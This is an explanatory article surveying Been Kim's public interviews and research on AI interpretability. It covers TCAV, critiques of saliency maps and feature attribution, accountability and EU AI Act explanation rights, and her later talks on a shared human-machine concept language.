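# Been Kim's public interviews on explaining AI, from Quanta Magazine in 2019 to the present

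## The 2019 Quanta interview and the method it describes

Been Kim is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, which aims to make an AI model's workings or decisions understandable to people. She is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and in 2019 she worked at Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups. Since then she has explained her work to the public in interviews, podcasts, talks and essays.

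Most of the models she studies are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers inside a layer are its activations, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Anyone who has the network can print every number in it. But no programmer wrote a rule such as "stripes mean zebra", and the network's equivalent of that rule is spread over many layers and thousands of connections. A network can therefore label a cell sample as cancerous without giving a reason that the doctor can check.

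Quanta Magazine published *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, John Pavlus's interview with Kim, on 10 January 2019. Kim recommends it on her homepage as an account of what she does and why.

### Understanding "just enough"

Kim divides interpretability into two branches. In the first, interpretability for science, researchers treat the network as an object of study and run experiments on it to learn "the gory details". Kim had put most of her effort into the second, interpretability for responsible use, where a person needs to understand only enough about a model to use it safely.

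Pavlus asked how anyone could have confidence in a system without fully understanding it. Kim imagined having to cut down a tree with a chainsaw. She doesn't know how the chainsaw works inside, but the manual lists what to be careful of to avoid cutting her fingers. With the manual to hand, she would pick the chainsaw over a handsaw. A handsaw is simpler, but the job would take her five hours. The analogy fairly describes what a user needs, but it is less helpful in explaining where manuals come from. Engineers who understood the chainsaw wrote its manual, and nobody understands a large neural network in the same way. Somebody has to write the network's manual by running tests on it, and Kim's method is a tool for doing so.

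Kim's main example is a doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer and wants to know that it has not picked up some random correlation in the data. Kim proposes checking whether the model responds to factors the doctor would consider, such as "fused glands" in the specimen, the patient's age, and past chemotherapy. She calls these "concepts", meaning human-level ideas rather than single pixels or numbers.

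On its own, a check like that can only reassure, but Kim disagreed when Pavlus suggested that the method was more about creating trust than understanding. She said that people are gullible and easy to fool into trusting something, and that the goal of interpretability is the opposite, to tell people when a system is not safe to use. Her second medical example fits that aim better. In it, doctors notice that a model gives positive predictions for many images with a bluish colour artifact. They test the concept "blue", and a high score reveals a fault. A model can respond to both fused glands and a blue tint, so passing the first test does not rule out this fault.

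### How TCAV works

The method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe in full in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst first collects a batch of images that show the concept and a second batch of random images. Kim suggested about 20 concept images in the interview, and the paper has experiments with 30. The analyst then runs both batches through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer $l$. An input $x$ produces a list of $m$ activations there, written $f_l(x)$, so each image is a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

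The analyst then trains a linear classifier on those points, leaving the network unchanged. The classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the concept images from the random images. The concept activation vector, $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept side.

The last step uses different images, the ones that belong to the class in question, $k$ (here, "cancer"). Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the rest of the network, the function that takes the activations at layer $l$ to the raw score for class $k$. For each image, one nudges the activations a tiny distance along the concept vector and sees which way the score moves:

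$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

This is a directional derivative, and Kim and colleagues call it the conceptual sensitivity. If it is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the cancer score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive:

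$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of all class-}k\text{ images}}$$

In a small example with invented numbers, the layer has only two activations, the vector for "fused glands" is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "blue tint" is (0.8, −0.6), and there are five cancer images.

| Image | Gradient of the cancer score | Sensitivity to fused glands | Sensitivity to blue tint |
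| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 5) | 6.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (2, 2.5) | 3.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1.6, 2) | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| 4 | (0.8, 1) | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 | −1.10 |

For image 1, the first sensitivity is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. Four of the five values in each column are positive, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 0.8. Yet on average, fused glands raise the cancer score strongly, by 2.65 per unit, while the blue tint lowers it slightly.

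So the score measures only how often a concept helps, not how much. Kim and colleagues note this in the paper and add that one could use a measure that takes size into account. Kim blurs the distinction in her interview with Quanta Magazine, where she describes plugging in the pictures of fused glands and asking how much the probability of a cancer prediction increases, with the answer as a number between zero and one. A reader would take 0.8 to mean a large increase. She also says, inaccurately, that if the probability did not go up, the concept was not important. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, while a score near 0 means that the concept counts against the class in almost every image, so a doctor would want to know if a blue tint scored near 0.

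### Guarding against meaningless vectors

Any two sets of images will yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and run a two-sided t-test on the scores. If the test cannot rule out a true score of 0.5, they discard the concept. In one layer of an image network, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras, but the test removed it. In the interview, Kim says the procedure rejects a concept vector whose effect is the same as a random vector's. This is close to the test in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which compares the mean score of the concept's vectors with the mean score of vectors built from random images alone, and requires a p-value below 0.01.

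The repetition deals with part of the problem. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the vector becomes more stable as the analyst adds random images, with its variance falling roughly as 1/N for N images. The score may still vary, for example from 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next, because of the hard cutoff at zero. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) compare the result for a concept with little real influence to a coin flip that more data does not fix.

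The invented example has this fault. If a new random batch turned the blue-tint vector clockwise by two degrees, its first four sensitivities would fall below zero and its score would drop from 0.8 to 0. The same turn would leave the score for fused glands at 0.8. Averaging over many runs helps, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. Analysts are most likely to be unsure beforehand about the borderline concepts, so a TCAV score from a single run should carry little weight.

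### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV's accuracy on networks whose reliance on pictures or captions they could measure separately. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong to different degrees. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture concept's score rose too.

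The team then tested saliency maps on the same task. These maps, then the usual way to explain an image classifier, mark how much each pixel mattered to the output. Fifty people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at images and their saliency maps, which were made with two methods for two of the networks. They rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the model's output. Their answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as people who were right.

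That is a bad result for saliency maps, and it supports Kim's remark about gullibility. The study is not quite a direct comparison with TCAV, though, because the fifty people never saw a TCAV score. The researchers compared those scores with the truth themselves, so the study doesn't show whether a lay reader would interpret 0.8 correctly, and some would not, given how the interview describes the number.

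The medical trial concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The model graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). For level 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, and it tended to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The eye specialist who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. Kim has this kind of use in mind, in which a domain expert finds a plausible reason for a known error. The example involves one expert and one model, and the paper does not test whether correcting the model stops the errors. In a July podcast episode, *Peeking Behind the Curtain of Algorithms*, Watkins, Leigh and Kim (2019) discussed TCAV and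 a related tool that helps doctors search medical images.

TCAV also revealed biases in two widely used image networks. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though nobody had trained the networks on gender. A person had to think of each concept before testing for it. When Pavlus raised this, Kim said that her group was writing up a version that discovers concepts automatically. She still thought that having people in the loop was the crux, because experts in high-stakes fields have their own lists of things to test. But later studies by Kim and others found that explanations of finished models tend to miss flaws that nobody thought to test for. The concepts must also be ones the data can express, and Kim said that "love" is really hard to show in pictures.

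### Was TCAV the first to go beyond pixels?

Kim told Pavlus that earlier methods explained networks only in terms of "input features", such as individual pixels. This is too strong as a claim about the whole field. Seven months before the TCAV paper, Bau, Zhou and colleagues had labelled the inner units of image networks with human concepts in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had marked about 1,200 objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they measured how much the image regions where it was most active (the top 0.5% of its values) overlapped with the regions people had marked as, say, "lamp". If the overlap was large enough, they called the unit a lamp detector. Among the top-layer units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written.

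Kim and colleagues cite this work in their own paper. Bau and colleagues measured whether a unit matches a concept, while TCAV measures whether moving towards the concept changes the network's answer. The two can differ because a network can contain a lamp detector that doesn't affect whether it calls a room a bedroom.

In the same reply, Kim addressed an objection from Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook. By her account, LeCun believes that neural networks are already very interpretable because one can look at every node and see its numerical value. Kim answered that this is fine for computers, but people don't talk in pixel values; they say there is a dog with really puffy hair.

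She was right about raw numbers, but the objection now has a better version. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that single neurons mostly make sense to people. Researchers had believed for years that networks fold unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which Cammarata attributes largely to poor tools and fixable faults in early networks. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained, by a preliminary estimate that counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. An older result points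 the same way. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the units of a layer together, keeping all the information, the number of distinct concepts they could detect fell by 80%.

If Cammarata is right, LeCun's nodes are a sensible place to look. But a human still has to describe what is found there (one of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic), so Kim's point about concepts still holds. A complete list of what each neuron does would greatly help the scientific branch of interpretability, but someone would still have to answer her doctor's question of whether blue tints raise the cancer score.

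### Why not build readable models in the first place?

Pavlus also asked why anyone should add explanations to a black box when they could build a model that people can follow from the start. Kim replied that models not designed for interpretability are already used everywhere for important work ("We have a lot of them at Google!"), and she wished good luck to anyone who offers to replace them all. Her method is for people who are given a model and cannot change it.

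Two months earlier, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University had made the opposite case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that was right everywhere could replace the model. Rudin also denies that a model has to be opaque to be accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida.

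Rudin's first argument is against explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. TCAV takes its derivatives from the network itself, so this argument mostly doesn't apply to it. Rudin also writes that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user how the network uses it, and this criticism does apply to TCAV. A TCAV score shows that fused glands push the network towards "cancer", but not how they combine with everything else. The COMPAS example is limited too, because the tool is opaque due to its owner's secrecy and its inputs are a table of facts about a person. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy.

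The two positions are closer than they sound. Kim's reply is about what is feasible for models already in use. It gives no reason to choose a black box for a new system that will make grave decisions, and she doesn't seem to think there is one. In 2014 she and Rudin published a readable model that reasons from example cases, and a year after the interview she co-wrote *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human concepts from the image and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so a doctor who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer. Its accuracy was comparable to that of standard models. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the predicted concept values can carry extra information about the image, which the final stage may come to rely on instead of the concepts, so people can still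 misread a model that was built to be readable.

### "We might just drop it"

Kim told Pavlus that humankind was deciding whether AI is good for us, and that without a solution to interpretability, "We might just drop it." Asked whether that was realistic, she said yes and pointed to expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. They had proved cheaper than human operators for certain tasks, she said, but nobody used them anymore. An "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, followed.

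Expert systems are an odd precedent for Kim's purpose, because they were logical models that people wrote by hand, and Rudin lists them among the forerunners of readable models. Their decline shows that people can abandon a technology after a period of enthusiasm, but it hardly shows that people do so because the technology is unreadable.

Kim hedged the prediction. She said people did not seem likely to abandon AI at the time, because of "all the hype and money in AI", but in the long run they might still turn away, perhaps out of fear or for lack of evidence. Nearly eight years later, AI use has grown instead. Wenkmann and Garreau, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, write that deep learning is increasingly used in high-stakes fields from medical diagnosis to autonomous vehicles, and in the same passage they call the inability to understand its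 predictions a serious risk. By October 2026 Cammarata was examining models with trillions of parameters. Kim did not say when people might turn away, so her warning may still come true, but so far hospitals and carmakers have adopted AI without waiting for interpretability.

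## Explanations as a requirement of law and accountability

The Quanta interview does not discuss law. Kim's fullest statements on whether AI systems should have to explain themselves are two papers she wrote with Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard University. The 2017 paper is about when people need an explanation, and the 2021 paper is about how to hold an AI system to account.

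### When a decision needs an explanation

At the start of *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote that by 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require algorithms to explain decisions that "significantly affect" people, the so-called right to explanation. Researchers were not ready for this because they had no agreed definition of interpretability and mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

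Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted ad servers, machines that sort letters by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance systems from the need for explanation. In such cases, either a mistake does little harm, or engineers have studied the problem and tested the system so well in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

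The need comes from what they call incompleteness, which means that nobody can fully write down what the system should do. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and include in their calculations. They can't do that for a goal they left out. A clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender can program a system not to discriminate in certain known ways and still miss others. An explanation is supposed to make the effects of such gaps visible.

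If explanations reveal only faults that somebody already suspects, a lender could test for those faults instead, and most of the argument for requiring explanations would no longer hold.

The paper also sets out three ways to evaluate an explanation method. Application-grounded evaluation tests it with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few factors a model uses. It costs the least and is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. It may also suit immature methods or cases where such experiments would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so a claim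 that explanations protect loan applicants would need a test with people who check loans.

### Five routes to accountability

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, define accountability as being able to find out whether an AI system is behaving as promised. The promise might concern safety for a self-driving car and fairness for a credit score. Choosing what to promise is a moral decision, which they leave to "the public and their representatives, not technologists". They describe five ways to check a system's behavior against the promise.

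| Route | Main strength | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency about data, training and code | Points to likely faults, such as a face detector trained largely on pale faces | A description cannot confirm that a fault is absent, and complex code may be unreadable |
| Inherently interpretable models | The explanation and the model are the same thing | Other models do much better on images, and a company may have to keep the model it has |
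| Post hoc inspection, including saliency maps and TCAV | Works on finished models, often without access to their insides | People tend to see what they expect |
| Measured performance, before and after release | Shows when there is a problem, even one made up of many small disparities | Somebody must choose in advance what to measure, and the figures may not give the cause |
| Properties guaranteed by design, such as a credit score that never falls as income rises | Needs little monitoring | The guarantee fails if its assumptions do |

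The last two routes don't require anyone to understand the model. For example, one US approval process for a medical imaging system compared how well experts did with and without it. This is a modest view for two interpretability researchers to take of their own field, since it treats explanation as one tool among several. They also write that one can argue, as Rudin does, that readable models are the "moral gold standard" in high-stakes situations. That is more favorable to such models than Kim's reply to Pavlus two years earlier.

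They are more hopeful about post hoc methods. They write that these methods are meant to expose all the relevant factors in a decision, and so let people discover flaws they were not looking for, or "unknown unknowns". In their example, a user looks at the saliency map for a model that recognises cash machines and wonders why it highlights the person standing in front of the machine. But the claim doesn't fit TCAV, which they put in the same group, because a TCAV analyst has to choose each concept to test.

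The article also warns of confirmation bias, as Kim had the year before in Åkerman's *Ask a Techspert* (2020), a question-and-answer piece on Google's blog. "Humans read what they want to read," she said. She wanted machines to communicate through clear statements based on quantitative data. Such statements help only if the numbers mean what readers think they mean, and Kim's own studies give reason to doubt both the pictures and the numbers.

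### Saliency maps that ignore the model

If a saliency map really explains a model's decision, damaging the model should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which Kim co-wrote, tested this in two ways. The first test took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and redrawing the maps at each stage. The second test shuffled the labels on small pictures of digits and clothes, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

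Plain gradients, which score each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It multiplies a kind of average gradient by the difference between each pixel and a baseline image, usually a black one. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the outline of a digit remained visible even after the network was randomized. But the map lost its original pattern of plus and minus signs, and its rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the picture could easily miss this change. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced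 pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed the modified tests. Guided backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to the model, and the original conclusion about it was probably too general. The warning about judging maps by eye still applies, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like for real images.

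### Why a feature's score can mislead

Two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, give each feature a number and come with mathematical guarantees. One is completeness. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the case to explain and $\phi_j$ the score of feature $j$, then

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, such as the training data or a single blank example, so the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average baseline output. The other guarantee, linearity, means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

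Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, including Kim, proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that these properties, which sound good for an explanation to a rejected loan applicant, make the scores unreliable. In an invented example, three loan models use only income. The applicant earns €50,000 and the baseline is a person who earns €20,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at €50,000 minus its output at €20,000.

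| Model | Output at €20,000 | at €49,000 | at €50,000 | at €51,000 | Score for income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 |

Income has the same score in models A and B, but a small pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C treat the applicant identically, but income has a score of zero in C.

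The proof works like this for any behaviour and any score. One fixes how the model should behave near the applicant, then bends the function further away until the baseline gives the desired score. If there are other features, one uses a model in which they have no effect, and linearity keeps them out of the calculation. Somebody who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether a pay rise would help. Suppose this person uses the score to test the hypothesis that it would. Specificity is the chance of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

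$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip does as well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case in question, that the baseline reaches beyond that neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and the scores are correct for them.

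This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets: five tables (one on credit approval) and three image collections. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tables, which are closer to the decisions the law is concerned with, simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better. No method did much better on the images, but there each feature was a single pixel, which few people would ask about.

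They propose instead to change the feature, run the model again and look at the result. They consider a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, and ask whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. For ten features that may act together, about 20,000 runs give roughly a 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. For a single feature, five runs give the same chance, according to their formula.

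Later work suggests that complexity is not the only problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for showing only that simple scores cannot capture complex models. It proves that scores also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring such features as a group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It offers regulators and practitioners a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is. Lenders should expect this problem because income, education and postcode tend to be correlated.

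### Flaws that nobody is looking for

Rerunning the model works if one knows which feature to change. The 2017 argument for explanation was about faults that nobody has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which Kim again co-authored, tested that case.

The researchers built flawed models on purpose. In one task, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. They added a false signal, a hospital's "MGH" tag, to the training images for one stage, so that the network could learn the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to a clean image switched the answer to the linked stage more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less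 than 10% of the time for every signal. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

Saliency maps could detect the tag when the analyst knew about it. On the hand X-rays, their average similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, while unrelated images score close to 0. But maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes if the analyst tested for them. Neither method reliably detected the blur, even when the analyst knew about it. A third method, which ranks the training images by their influence on an answer, responded to all three signals, but the analyst had to know the signal and pick a test image that contained it.

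In a statistical test of only the six medical concepts, such as the wrist, the analyst found no difference between the TCAV scores of flawed and normal models. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the comparison made it easier for TCAV to detect flaws than it would be in practice, because a hospital with a flawed model usually has no normal version to compare it with.

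The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. It warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
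| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that with a warning only TCAV led people to reject the flawed model. Even without a warning, though, people who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, while people who saw no explanation gave the two the same median rating. The explanations may have made people hesitate, but a 3 is a neutral rating, and a hospital with no strong view of the model may still install it.

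This undercuts the claim about unknown unknowns that Kim had published a year earlier. A user may still notice the person in front of the cash machine, but only if the flaw is visible and the user looks at an image that contains it. The user then needs another test to rule out a false alarm. Automatic concept discovery, which Kim had mentioned to Pavlus, would help only in part, because according to the 2022 paper it could find the tag but not the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the signal is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective. For now, though, the evidence for explanations is weakest in the cases where Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people most needed them.

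### What EU law asks for

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in 2026.

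The EU's AI Act goes further. It entered into force in August 2024, after both of Kim's papers with Doshi-Velez. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the official AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, even if a human made the final decision. People affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, even if another company built it. Kim's usual example, a model that diagnoses cancer, would normally count as high-risk under separate rules for medical products, so Article 86 would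 not cover it.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no such systems until the classification rules take effect.

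Organisations can meet part of this duty without any interpretability research. A bank can tell an applicant what score the system produced, what data went into it, and how much weight the loan officer gave it. Explaining "the main elements of the decision" is harder. The bank might print a list of SHAP scores, and the applicant would probably read a high score for income as advice to earn more. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score does not support that reading. It would be better to rerun the model with a higher income and report the result, or to use a model simple enough to understand directly.

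Article 86 does not specify a method for explanations or how accurate they must be. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A rerun easily meets that standard, because anyone with access to the model can repeat it. But it covers only the applicant's own case. An applicant who suspects that the bank more often turns down similar people from one district needs figures on thousands of other decisions, and Article 86 gives no right to those.

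## The 2022 and 2023 talks and podcasts: a shared language with machines

By 2022 Kim wanted interpretability to do more than check finished models. That year she gave an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, she described the ultimate goal as "a language that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". She expected it to be imperfect, as every language is, but useful. To develop it, she thought researchers would have to study AI models as scientific objects, the branch of the field she had put less effort into in 2019.

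Her main example was "move 37", according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked very strange to commentators and then turned the game in its favor. Kim would have liked to ask the program why it played the move. She pictured what people can represent and what machines can represent as two overlapping regions, with move 37 in the part only machines can represent. She wanted the language to enlarge the overlap, to reflect the nature of machines as human languages reflect human nature, and to expand what people know.

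Kim added that the language would probably not resemble any human language and that different tasks would need different languages. So "language" here loosely means any dependable way of learning from a model. TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), a podcast episode from 9 May, covers her choice of the word, among other topics. The Gradient's *Been Kim* (2022), an episode from August, also covers the keynote, along with TCAV's limitations and her work on chess.

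### Imperfect advice in a kitchen

Explanations from machines will often contain errors, and one study in the keynote measured how such errors affect people. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, had 105 people play a chef who must deliver meals on time. A planning program gave advice through a character called Manager Molly. Some players were told only to chop the tomato. Others were also told which meal it was for. A third version listed every meal the tomato could be for, in this case the salad, the pasta and the veggie burger.

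Each kind of advice went to two groups of 15 players. One group got correct advice, and the other got advice in which the researchers had replaced about 15% of the recommendations with steps for a later meal. A seventh group played without advice. The groups given faulty advice followed the good recommendations at similar rates, but players who knew the intended meal avoided more of the bad ones. That difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. In a final game without advice, the players who had seen the intended meals did best. AIhub reported that people learned as well from faulty advice that included a goal as from perfect advice.

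The explanations probably helped because they exposed mistakes. If the next order was pasta and Molly's explanation was that the salad needed a tomato, players could see the error. The explanations could state what a step was for because people had defined the planner's goals in advance. It is harder to identify what a step in a neural network is for. The researchers had also told players to look out for bad advice, which may have contributed. The kitchen game shows that people can benefit from an accurate account of a faulty plan, but it doesn't test explanations that misdescribe the system.

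### Models as aliens

At the end of 2022 the AI newsletter The Batch published Kim's essay *Been Kim*, in which she calls models "our complex aliens". Researchers, she argues, build explanation tools by intuition and trial and error, and many of the tools have behaved unexpectedly. She compares this with drug development, where clinical trials are essential but biology and genetics supply principles for making the drug. She cites a Tübingen team's finding that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. A user who sees an elephant's outline in a saliency map should be wary of concluding that the network used the outline, because it may have used the skin's texture.

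The comparison is good, but it also supports the engineers' position. Researchers may use biology to find a promising drug, but they need a trial on patients to learn whether it works. The nearest equivalent for an explanation is the test with real users that Kim and Doshi-Velez asked for in 2017.

In *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a guest lecture at Stanford University, Kim (2023) described experiments in which two AI agents cook tomato soup together. Her team built each agent's network so that some of its units represented named concepts, such as where the other agent was and which way it faced. They then overwrote one concept at a time and measured how far the agents' reward fell. Kim had expected position to matter most, but orientation did, because the direction an agent faces is the first sign of where it will go next.

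This method needs concepts that people can already name. Kim also described a way to group agents' behaviour without labels, but it doesn't explain the groups, and she warned that it would not help with a "super human concept". When a student asked why machines could not describe themselves in human terms, she replied that TCAV had been an attempt at this. She thought human concepts got people "halfway" and remained useful in some applications, but people have no vocabulary for something like move 37.

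### Jeong and the two circles

Kim turned this into an argument about safety in December 2023, at a workshop on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act on human values. Kim (2023) began *Alignment and Interpretability* with the Korean word *jeong*, which means a slow-growing attachment that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, and never romantic. She said an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand it.

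She then drew two circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for the machine's. The part of M outside H, "M minus H", contains move 37. If the circles were identical, people would still have to decide which values they wanted, but they could then concentrate on the engineering. Since the circles differ, a machine may have no concept that matches a human value, or it may represent the value in a form people don't recognise. Kim also expects a machine's surprising behaviour to come mostly from M minus H. She concluded that people must learn new concepts, and said this "might be the only way". She blamed some of her own field's failures, including those of saliency maps, on pretending that M equals H.

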